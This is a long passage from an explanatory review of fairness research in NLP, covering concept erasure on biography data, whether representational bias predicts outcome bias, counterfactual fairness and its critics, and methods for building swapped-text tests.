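Many of the experiments on whether erasure makes decisions fairer use the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them from sixteen web crawls between 2014 and 2018 by searching for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. Professors are the largest occupational group, with 118,400 people, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406.

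The gap in true positive rates for an occupation is the difference between the shares of women and men in that occupation whom the model classified correctly. The "typical gap" is the root mean square of these gaps over all 28 occupations, so large gaps count for more than small ones.

For the simplest model, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.85, and deleting names and pronouns only lowered it to 0.74. Each time a recruiter used such a model, existing imbalances would get worse. One round reduced women's share of the surgeons to 11.6%, and a second round at the same rates would reduce it to about 9%.

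De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap, so the gaps did not simply reflect how much the model relied on gender.

Erasure usually narrows the gaps, but by widely varying amounts. With BERT's representations, nullspace projection and LEACE each cut the typical gap by about half or more. The table also includes Ravfogel and colleagues' results for two simpler encoders and a later test of LEACE from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025).

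| Method | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, word counts | 20.3 points | 12.4 points | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Nullspace projection, word embeddings | 18.4 points | 8.9 points | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| LEACE, later test | 14.2 points | 12.1 points | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| LEACE, later test, classifier retrained | 14.2 points | 13.1 points | 81.6% | 81.6% |

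LEACE removed only about two points of the gap in the later test, and about one point after retraining. A method that looks very effective in one setup can therefore look nearly useless in another.

Where erasure worked well, it also weakened the link between the gap and existing imbalances. In *LEACE*, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39.

Removing the attribute more thoroughly can make a classifier much less accurate at its main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports one setting in which an attacker identified gender 64.1% of the time and the occupation classifier was 70.2% accurate. In the strictest setting, the attacker's accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to what it would get by always guessing the more common gender, but the occupation classifier was only 54.2% accurate.

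Erasure seems to help less when the attribute and the label are unrelated in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues' projection cut the gap between dialects by two-thirds when dialect and sentiment were strongly linked, but only from 19 to 16 points when they were unrelated. The remaining gap may exist because the model processes one dialect less well, which hiding the author's group would not fix.

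### Comparing leakage with outcomes

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured both leakage and outcomes for eight training methods. The fairness score below is 100 minus the typical gap in true positive rates.

| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: attacker accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
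| No debiasing | 61.2 | 87.9% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| Nullspace projection | 85.6 | 86.7% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Diverse adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 90.6 | 88.4% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| Equalising the groups' losses | 90.1 | 85.7% | 88.4 | 97.2% |
| Giving the model each person's group | 90.1 | 100% | 90.4 | 100% |
| Contrastive, groups mixed overall | 88.1 | 54.2% | 84.3 | 76.3% |
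| Contrastive, groups mixed within labels | 84.1 | 80.1% | 85.2 | 84.9% |

Shen and colleagues' two contrastive methods train the encoder to keep different labels apart while mixing the groups together. The method that mixes the groups overall hid the attribute best on both datasets, but on the biographies it gave slightly less fair results than no debiasing. The model that received each person's group as an input was among the fairest, because it could use the group to correct for differences. FairBatch made the tweet classifier much fairer without reducing leakage.

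Across the eight methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and treating the groups equally was 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. These figures come from thousands of points simulated from five runs of each method, but because there are only eight methods, they are weak evidence of the relationship's exact strength.

The results are consistent with the theory. In 15 of the 16 cases, the attacker was right more than 76% of the time, and at 76% accuracy, selection rates can still differ by 52 percentage points. The fairness score also measures equal opportunity, which even perfect removal does not guarantee. But the results are good evidence against assuming that the partial removal most methods achieve will make outcomes fairer.

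Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a related comparison in *fairlib*, tuning and selecting the models in a consistent way. On the tweets, most methods gave similar results, and nullspace projection did clearly worse. On the biographies, balancing the groups in the training data was the only method that improved both fairness (to 90.5) and accuracy (from 82.3% to 83.8%). A standard adversary was just as fair (90.7) but less accurate (81.7%). Better tuning and model selection led the standard adversary, the diverse adversaries, FairBatch and nullspace projection to better results than in their original papers. Some of the differences between methods in earlier studies may therefore have come from how carefully each was tuned.

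### Word associations and application bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotypes in embeddings by comparing how close two sets of words, such as male and female terms, are to two others, such as career and family terms. Leakage instead measures whether a classifier can identify a person's group.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts how a finished system behaves. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by resampling the training text or by adjusting the embeddings after training, and used them to train hundreds of models. Some models detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and others did coreference resolution in English, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to.

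"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no relationship between bias in word embeddings, measured by WEAT, and bias in a model's results that held across tasks and languages. In coreference resolution, a higher WEAT score went with more biased results for one type of embedding (word2vec) but not for another (fastText). In English hate-speech detection, the gap between groups in recall (the share of hateful posts the model found) rose with the WEAT score when the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly, but fell as the score rose when they resampled the training text. The paper recommends measuring bias in the application itself.

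One objection is that the two measurements covered different things. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests, the correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. The choice of dataset also affects the correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure of bias in representations that had correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation when it was computed on a different dataset.

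*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for noise and for mismatches between the metrics. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) extends the finding to leakage, reporting that how easily a classifier can recover a protected attribute is largely unrelated to how equally a model performs across groups.

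### Tests on recent language models

Associations also do not reliably predict decisions in recent LLMs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, using Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or ordinary background.

In the first part of the test, each model had to divide 100 points among possible status levels for a surname. Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, with differences ranging from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

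In the second part, the models scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with the same evidence under different surnames. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames.

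The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Several models provided stronger evidence, because they had a clear association but almost no effect on decisions. However, every profile contained explicit evidence about the candidate, and associations might matter more when a model has less evidence.

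Other recent work gives more support to measuring bias inside the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies obscured the link between bias in a model and bias in its applications by using different metrics for each. Using the same metrics for both, it reports evidence that a pre-trained model's biases can carry over to its applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that many of the early negative results came from static word embeddings, which differ considerably from modern LLMs making decisions.

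### When hiding the attribute works

Hiding the attribute should work best when the attribute itself causes the difference in treatment. Karvonen and Marks compared matching résumés, so the groups were equally qualified, and their edit removed most of the gap in interview rates. With equal base rates, Zhao and Gordon's minimum error was zero, so treating the groups equally did not require any mistakes. The choice of edit still matters. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt on two small models that removed about half the bias and did not generalise well to other prompts.

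Hiding the attribute can also correct for biased labels. Peña and colleagues trained a résumé scorer on scores that contained a gender bias. Removing gendered words equalised the numbers of men and women among the top 500 candidates and made the scorer better at finding suitable candidates.

Erasure can narrow gaps, though sometimes only very slightly. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), removing directions found from people's written profiles narrowed the gender gap from 2.8% to 1.4% in posts about mathematics, but only from 9.9% to 9.5% in posts about English. Removing random directions barely changed the gaps, which indicates that the improvement came from the information removed rather than from general damage to the representation.

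Removing nonlinear information may help more. *Shielded Representations* reports that its nonlinear method narrowed the gender gaps in the biographies significantly more than the linear methods did, with a slight loss of accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that its method balanced fairness and accuracy better than competing methods in the sentiment task, whether fairness was measured by demographic parity or by the gap in true positive rates.

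Hiding the attribute can also cover decisions that no one has made yet, which measuring outcomes cannot do. An employer can check its own screener's selection rates, but a company that sells embeddings to thousands of employers cannot check the rates for all of them, so it has more reason to reduce leakage of the attribute. For highly selective jobs, though, it would have to remove almost all of the leakage.

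## What counterfactual fairness requires

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. Leakage and selection rates describe whole groups, so neither shows whether a model treats a particular applicant fairly in this sense. No one can observe what would have happened, so the definition depends on a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what.

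### The definition and the three steps

A structural causal model has background factors U, which nothing observed in the model influences, and observed variables, here the protected attribute A and the person's other features X. It also has an equation for each observed variable, which calculates that variable from its causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x and attribute a,

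P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means "with the attribute set to a′". Both sides start from the same facts about the real person, and only the value we set differs. The formula uses probabilities because those facts may leave the background factors uncertain.

Working out a counterfactual takes three steps:

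1. Infer the background factors from what we know about the person.
2. Set the attribute to the other value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute, keeping the background factors as they were.

Suppose the model for a test score is X = 2A + U, where A is 0 or 1. A person with A = 1 and a score of 5 must have U = 3. Setting A to 0 and recomputing gives a score of 3.

| | Actual | Counterfactual |
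|---|---|---|
| Attribute A | 1 | 0 |
| Background factor U | 3 | 3 |
| Score X | 5 | 3 |
| Predictor that uses X | 5 | 3 |
| Predictor that uses U | 3 | 3 |

The predictor that uses X is unfair even though A is not one of its inputs. The fair predictor needs A to calculate U as X − 2A. More generally, any predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the attribute does not influence.

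Kusner and colleagues compare each person with a counterfactual version of the same person. This is different from treating people with the same score alike, because people who share a score may have quite different background factors. Someone with A = 0 who also scores 5 has U = 5, so the fair predictor rates that person above the first person.

"Counterfactual Fairness" uses car insurance to show the danger of ignoring a protected attribute. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. In a linear model, including race fixes this because the insurer can then isolate the part of the colour preference that reflects aggression.

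A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction be the same whether everyone's attribute were set to one value or the other. Kusner and colleagues reject it because a model could strongly favour half the population and strongly disfavour the other half without changing the average.

### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the entrance exam (the LSAT). They believed that race and sex influenced both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so a fair predictor could not use any of the observed features directly.

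They therefore built two predictors from background factors. One assumes that race, sex and an unobserved level of "knowledge" together affect all of a student's grades and scores, and it estimates that level for each student. The other predicts earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then keeps only the difference between each student's actual and predicted results, much like calculating X − 2A.

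| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Uses everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Leaves out race and sex | 0.894 |
| Uses estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Uses the differences from prediction | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were only 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used all the features. This difference may overstate the loss of accuracy, since Kusner and colleagues thought the first-year grades were biased too.

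To check the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, while changing sex made little difference because sex barely affected the scores in the fitted model. This demonstrates the calculation but can't show that the knowledge model is right. They acknowledge that equations like these are generally impossible to confirm, even with experiments, because many different sets of equations fit the same data.

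### Allowing some routes and not others

Sometimes an attribute affects a decision in a way many people would accept. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but 35% of female applicants got in. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that within departments, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

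*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this example if there are no hidden common causes. On that assumption, the nine-point gap would make the admissions process counterfactually unfair even if every department had ignored sex. *SPARC* (2024) argues more generally that requiring an attribute to have no effect can be too strict when the attribute legitimately influences the outcome.

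In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) propose changing the attribute only along the causal paths judged unfair. In the Berkeley admissions example, they treat the effect of sex through department choice as fair. To calculate a path-specific counterfactual, we work through the variables in causal order, using the attribute's changed value along the unfair paths and its actual value along the others. If every path counts as unfair, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, 2022).

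Suppose an employer scores applicants by adding a past manager's rating to points for their chosen field, then subtracting one point if they belong to group B. Prejudiced managers have lowered group B's ratings by two points, and members of group B tend to choose fields that earn three fewer points. The employer considers group membership's effect on the score acceptable only when it comes through choice of field. An applicant from group B has a rating of 4 and 5 points for field.

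| | Rating | Field | Direct penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4 | 5 | −1 | 8 |
| Group changed on the unfair routes only | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Group changed on every route | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |

Chiappa and Gillam's method would use the total of 11. It corrects the rating but keeps the information the rating contains about the individual, whereas the earlier methods they describe discard it. If a low rating had also led the applicant towards a lower-scoring field, the method would correct that part of the field score too.

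The calculation doesn't show which routes are fair. For example, if women avoided a department because it had treated them badly, few people would call the effect of department choice fair.

### Whose attribute a text expresses

A text can give clues about the protected attribute of its author, that of the person it describes, or neither. A tweet in African American English gives clues about its author, a biography about its subject, and "Some people are gay" only mentions a group. The author and the person described are usually the same in a résumé but different in a reference letter.

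Changing a mention of an identity takes only a word or two. Garg and colleagues stress that they change the content of a comment and not anyone's identity, so they avoid the harder question of how a person's life would have differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that swapping the pronouns in a biography is not enough, because the person's career might have differed too. Changing an attribute of the author could affect the text's dialect and topic, and whether the author would have written it at all.

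Applying the three steps in full would require an equation that generates the whole text from the attribute and the background factors, which is unrealistic for ordinary prose. Most tests therefore swap a few words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Swapping words in a résumé resembles a path-specific test that checks only whether the attribute affects the decision through those words. A screening model could pass this test and still reject women for career breaks that they would not have taken as men.

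Changing the identity term in a sentence should sometimes change a model's output. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier that scored them equally would be wrong. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Large language models add another difficulty because their answers are open-ended. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare prompts that differ only in how they express race or gender. They require the model to be about equally likely to give any combination of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone in response to both prompts, though the wording may differ. They labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic information should affect a correct answer, and they require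 invariance only for pairs where it should not.

### Whether the text causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, looked for a way to train an invariant model without any swapped texts. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. When Z is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness. No one ever sees both versions of the text, but an invariant predictor must also satisfy a condition that a developer can check in ordinary data. The condition depends on how the data arose.

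Sometimes the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review, for example, and then vote on whether it was helpful. If predictions of helpfulness should not depend on the review's sentiment, an invariant predictor can use only the parts of the text that sentiment does not influence. In Veitch and colleagues' model those parts are statistically independent of sentiment, so the predictions must be too:

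f(X) ⊥ Z.

In other cases, the label causes the text. A film reviewer settles on a star rating and writes a review to explain it. The film's genre also affects the words and may be associated with the rating, perhaps because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings. The parts of the text that genre does not influence still reflect the rating, so an invariant predictor's output can differ between genres overall. It must not differ between genres among reviews with the same rating:

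f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of the protected attribute overall, while equalised odds requires them to be independent of it among people with the same label. An invariant résumé screener must satisfy one or the other, depending on what its labels record. If they record which applicants recruiters called after reading their résumés, the text caused the label, and the screener must satisfy demographic parity. If they record who is really qualified, the qualifications shaped the text, and the screener must satisfy equalised odds.

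These results depend on why the group and the label are linked. The demographic parity result holds if a hidden common cause links them, but not if the data include or exclude people partly because of their group and label. With that kind of selection and some further assumptions, the required condition is equalised odds even when the text causes the label. The model in which the label causes the text also assumes that group membership does not affect the label, which would be false if discrimination had kept some applicants from becoming qualified.

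Veitch and colleagues train such a predictor by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between groups, either overall or within each label. They note that an adversary could replace this penalty, so their theorem also gives a causal basis for deciding whether the adversary should see the true label.

The choice of penalty mattered in their experiments with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal associated with the review score. The score causes the text, so the correct penalty compares predictions within each label. With that penalty, reversing the signal changed only 1.4% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% at best with the overall penalty. Using the overall penalty to stabilize predicted probabilities also greatly reduced accuracy.

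In another experiment, Veitch and colleagues had a model predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing". The model was meant to ignore the review's sentiment, which they tested by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty, which was the wrong one for this task, made the model more sensitive to the swaps. The same penalty worked well when the model predicted helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label. It also helped on new data in which the link between sentiment and votes was reversed, where a model without any penalty could do worse than chance.

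None of these experiments involved a protected attribute, so they are better evidence about choosing a penalty than about fairness to people. Satisfying the right condition also does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, which must hold for every text, because the condition applies only to whole distributions.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify cases in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness criterion. They assume that the attribute and the label do not affect each other, apart from errors in recording the label, and that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

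| Source of the link between group and label | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The group affects how accurately the label is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
| The group and the label affect who is in the data | Wealthier people and ill people have more laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| The group and the features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for its own customers | Calibration (a given prediction is equally reliable for each group) |

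Counterfactual fairness partly answers the question of which group criterion to choose, but it requires choosing a causal model instead, and the data alone may not be enough to determine which model is correct.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated high-risk, and ask what it would mean for him to have been White, though they don't try to settle the question. He might have been born to White parents, or his own parents might have been born White. He might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

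Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that adding detail to a causal model would not solve the problem. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that we can change one causal link without changing how the others work. They argue that sex does not fit this assumption because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it to being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass is part of being Catholic, not an effect of some separate property of Catholicness, and if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In the same way, they say, the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in our society.

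Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of earlobes to show why this matters for fairness. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but the decision would lack the special wrongness of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If we strip away the social patterns around sex to isolate its "direct effect", we also remove what makes acting on it discriminatory. This is a particular problem for path-specific fairness, which has to separate the effect of sex itself from the effect of department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather model what makes up a social category. They accept that this would still require a moral theory to determine which treatment is wrong, and they offer no test that a developer could run on a classifier.

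Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that a developer must first say what race is. If race is a biological trait, it may make sense to change it in one person and hold everything else fixed, but they consider that view scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power relations create race, it is doubtful that one person's race could vary separately from them. They add that the answer to a counterfactual question depends on which imagined worlds count as similar to ours, and that people with different experiences may disagree about which ones do. They leave room for some uses of counterfactuals, but want developers to state which conception of race they adopted, why, and whom they consulted.

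Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. They also point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race to change. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects the inference that race can't meaningfully be a cause just because no one could change all of its many aspects at once. Silva also co-wrote the original definition.

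Counterfactual fairness keeps only the background factors fixed and lets a person's test scores or career change. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe it as keeping everything else about the person the same, which isn't quite right. But much of their criticism still applies, because someone has to decide what would change and by how much.

The objections are strongest when a developer has to invent a whole alternative life, as with Bob. They are much weaker for a name on a résumé, because anyone can change the name and see whether the decision changes. This test shows how the model responds to the name, but whether that response amounts to racial discrimination depends on what the name means to people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that causal diagrams leave out that meaning.

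### Whether it is only demographic parity

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the causal modeling adds little. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor has the same distribution of predictions in every group if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. Silva agrees that this holds in the simple case where the predictor uses only those background factors.

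Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity when the background factors differ between groups. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified, and a résumé screener selects exactly the qualified applicants. It fails demographic parity because its selection rates differ between the groups. If group membership has no effect on anyone's qualifications, and the gap exists only because the job advertisement reached more of the qualified people in group A, the screener is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's group would not change whether that applicant was qualified. If the gap exists because group B had worse schools, the same screener, with the same selection rates, is counterfactually unfair, because some of the applicants it rejects would have been qualified had they belonged to group A.

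Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that any predictor with demographic parity can easily be turned into a counterfactually fair one. Their proof defines the background factor as the prediction itself. Demographic parity makes this factor independent of the protected attribute, and a predictor that repeats it does not change when we set the attribute to another value. They acknowledge choosing the causal model themselves.

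Silva replies that defining something as a background factor does not make it one. In the earlier example, X − 2A satisfies demographic parity and is counterfactually fair if each person has a single background factor U. But suppose each person has two, U₀ and U₁, with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. The score X is U₀ if A = 0 and 2 + U₁ if A = 1. The person who scored 5 with A = 1 has U₁ = 3, so the prediction is 3. With A = 0, the prediction would have been U₀, which could be −1. If the correlation between the two factors is 0.5, the counterfactual prediction for such people would average 1.5.

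Both versions produce the same data. Even randomly assigning A would not distinguish them, because each person would be observed with only one value of A. Demographic parity therefore can't establish counterfactual fairness without further causal assumptions. However, a failure of demographic parity rules out counterfactual fairness whenever the background factors are independent of the group.

Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for achieving demographic parity beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of those three algorithms, though, just left out the protected attributes. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace this approach, and that an algorithm's results are weak evidence about the definition if its causal model is wrong.

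Silva takes more seriously the criticism that counterfactually fair admissions could harm some of the students admitted. A counterfactually fair predictor may rate an applicant highly because that person would have done well without a disadvantage, but the disadvantage may continue after admission, and a student who then fails has lost time and money. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair scores to rank everyone else. He also wants institutions to take on more of the losses when students fail, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable course.

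## Building swapped texts and measuring the gap

Changing a few words in a text and running the model again tests part of the causal question. The test requires making pairs of texts and then summarising the differences between the model's outputs, and choices at either step can change the result considerably.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues limit the test to identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Asian". They call their standard counterfactual token fairness, where a token is a word or word fragment that a model treats as one unit. A substitution function swaps two terms, a and a′, wherever either appears in a text. Applying it to every pair of terms on a list gives Φ(x), the set of all counterfactuals of the text x, which is empty if x contains no identity terms.

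A classifier f meets the standard if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the developer will accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they calculate

gap(x) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x),

and average this over all texts that have counterfactuals.

The toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic also scored the same sentence with other terms in place of "gay". The last column shows each sentence's gap, calculated as if these five terms were the whole list.

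| "Some people are ..." | Toxicity score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |

For "gay", the four differences are 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, which average 0.78. The classifier's average gap was 0.14 on real non-toxic comments from an internet forum, with 35 identity terms. Garg and colleagues used only comments of ten tokens or fewer, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense.

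The tolerance applies to every pair, but the gap is an average, so it can be small even when one pair fails badly. If one pair differs by 0.96 and 19 others don't differ at all, the gap is only 0.048. A developer should therefore also look at the largest differences.

### Ways of making pairs

| Method | Example of a change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks | "The situation makes him/her feel angry" | The length and variety of real text |
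| Swapping one listed word | "She is going to church" to "He is going to church" | Pronoun agreement and related words |
| Swapping several words | "She is going to church" to "He is going to temple" | Dialect, and facts that no longer fit |
| Swapping names | The same résumé under another name | Clues in the rest of the résumé |
| Rewriting by a language model | A whole résumé rewritten for another group | Unintended changes in tone or content |

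Templates are the easiest way to build swapped texts. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) describes a test with about two million examples, all made from a single template. Template sentences are usually short and express one idea, so testing on them gives little evidence of how a model handles a long letter or résumé.

Researchers can use word lists to alter real texts, but swapping one word at a time often produces nonsense. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church", where replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" leaves the statue in a church. Similarly, if only "He" is changed in "He and his friends", "his" no longer agrees with it. Lohia's method swaps the sensitive words both separately and in combination, then uses a grammar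 checker and language models to filter out unrealistic results.

Swapping identity terms can leave a sentence grammatical but no longer sensible as a statement about the world. One of Lohia's examples says that a nation's history only started when "the white man" arrived. If "the black woman" replaces "the white man", the sentence no longer refers to colonial settlement, and a model could reasonably respond differently. Lohia also substitutes opposites for some of the words that most influenced the classifier, so "a polite white man" can become "a rude black woman". A sentiment classifier should respond to "rude", so this pair can't isolate the effect of race or sex.

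Lohia measures the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the predicted label, and treats a higher rate as a sign that the method has found more unfairness. But the flip rate also rises with the number of swaps per text. If each swap had an independent 2% chance of changing the label for a reason unrelated to unfairness, one swap per text would give a flip rate of 2%, and ten would give about 18%.

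Word lists can't change dialect, so Hofmann and colleagues' test needed complete texts in each dialect. A language model can, in principle, rewrite dialect, pronouns and related facts together, but it is hard to control what else it changes. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés, for example, also differed in tone. In *SCOPE*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write 120,640 pairs of prompts. Early attempts produced repetitive sentences and some pairs that were not counterfactual, so they gave the model step-by-step instructions with examples. Anyone using this method should read a sample of the pairs side by side before trusting the results.

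### What else a name suggests

Swapping names avoids most of these problems, but a name can also suggest age and social class. An American called Linda is probably older than one called Madison. If a test compares Linda with a young man's name, the gap could reflect age as well as sex. The Chilean surnames in Abdullah X's test signaled class, for example. If the Black-sounding names in a test are more common in poor families than the White-sounding ones, the test will mix the effects of race and class.

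It helps to use many names for each group and to match them across groups by typical year of birth and family background. A tester can also swap names within a group. If replacing one White man's name with another changes the scores as much as replacing it with a Black man's name, the model is sensitive to names generally, and the test gives little evidence of racial bias. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which studies language models in hiring, compared demographic changes in résumés with same-group name changes, altered spacing and typos.

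### Rewording the test

The wording around the swapped term also affects the measured gap. Seshadri and colleagues reworded the templates from four existing bias tests, keeping their meaning similar, and had NLP experts review the new versions. They then ran the original and reworded templates on models based on RoBERTa.

One test measured the share of positive traits that the model associated more strongly with men than with women. The share was 22% for sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]", 67% with "was" in place of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". In another test, changing the template from active to passive voice reversed the direction of the gender gap.

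For sentiment, 13 of the 40 reworded templates led to a different verdict from the original. Nine of these went from a statistically significant difference in favour of men to no significant difference, which can happen after a small change, and only one reversed from favouring men to favouring women. Still, a tester who used only one wording could have reached almost any conclusion about the trait test.

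RoBERTa dates from 2019, and newer models can respond to rewording in other ways. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether language models rate places differently on traits such as their residents' intelligence. Two commercial models looked less biased, and four rewordings gave no sign that this was due only to the original wording. However, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence from 10% to 61% when the prompt gave a place's coordinates. Discarding refusals would then leave a much smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers to compare, so it is better to count refusals as an outcome and report them for each group.

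### When the answers should differ

Some score gaps are correct, as with the asymmetric pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues avoid most such pairs by focusing on comments that human raters labelled non-toxic. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks one vulnerable group, replacing that group with almost any other makes the comment harmless, so the scores should differ for most of its pairs. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, so the scores should match.

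The heuristic is reasonable for toxicity but has exceptions. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when a swap turns it into "white power". Garg and colleagues also warn that other tasks, such as sentiment analysis, may not have such a convenient division between labels.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has too often treated every difference between groups as bias, as did 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models by their count. They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict a senior job to Jewish applicants under American law. The other four concern values, such as which of two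 assumptions about people would be more harmful.

They use two scores:

- DiffAware is the share of correct answers among the questions where the groups should be distinguished.
- CtxtAware is A/(A + W), where A is the number of correct distinctions and W is the number of times the model distinguished between groups that it should have treated alike.

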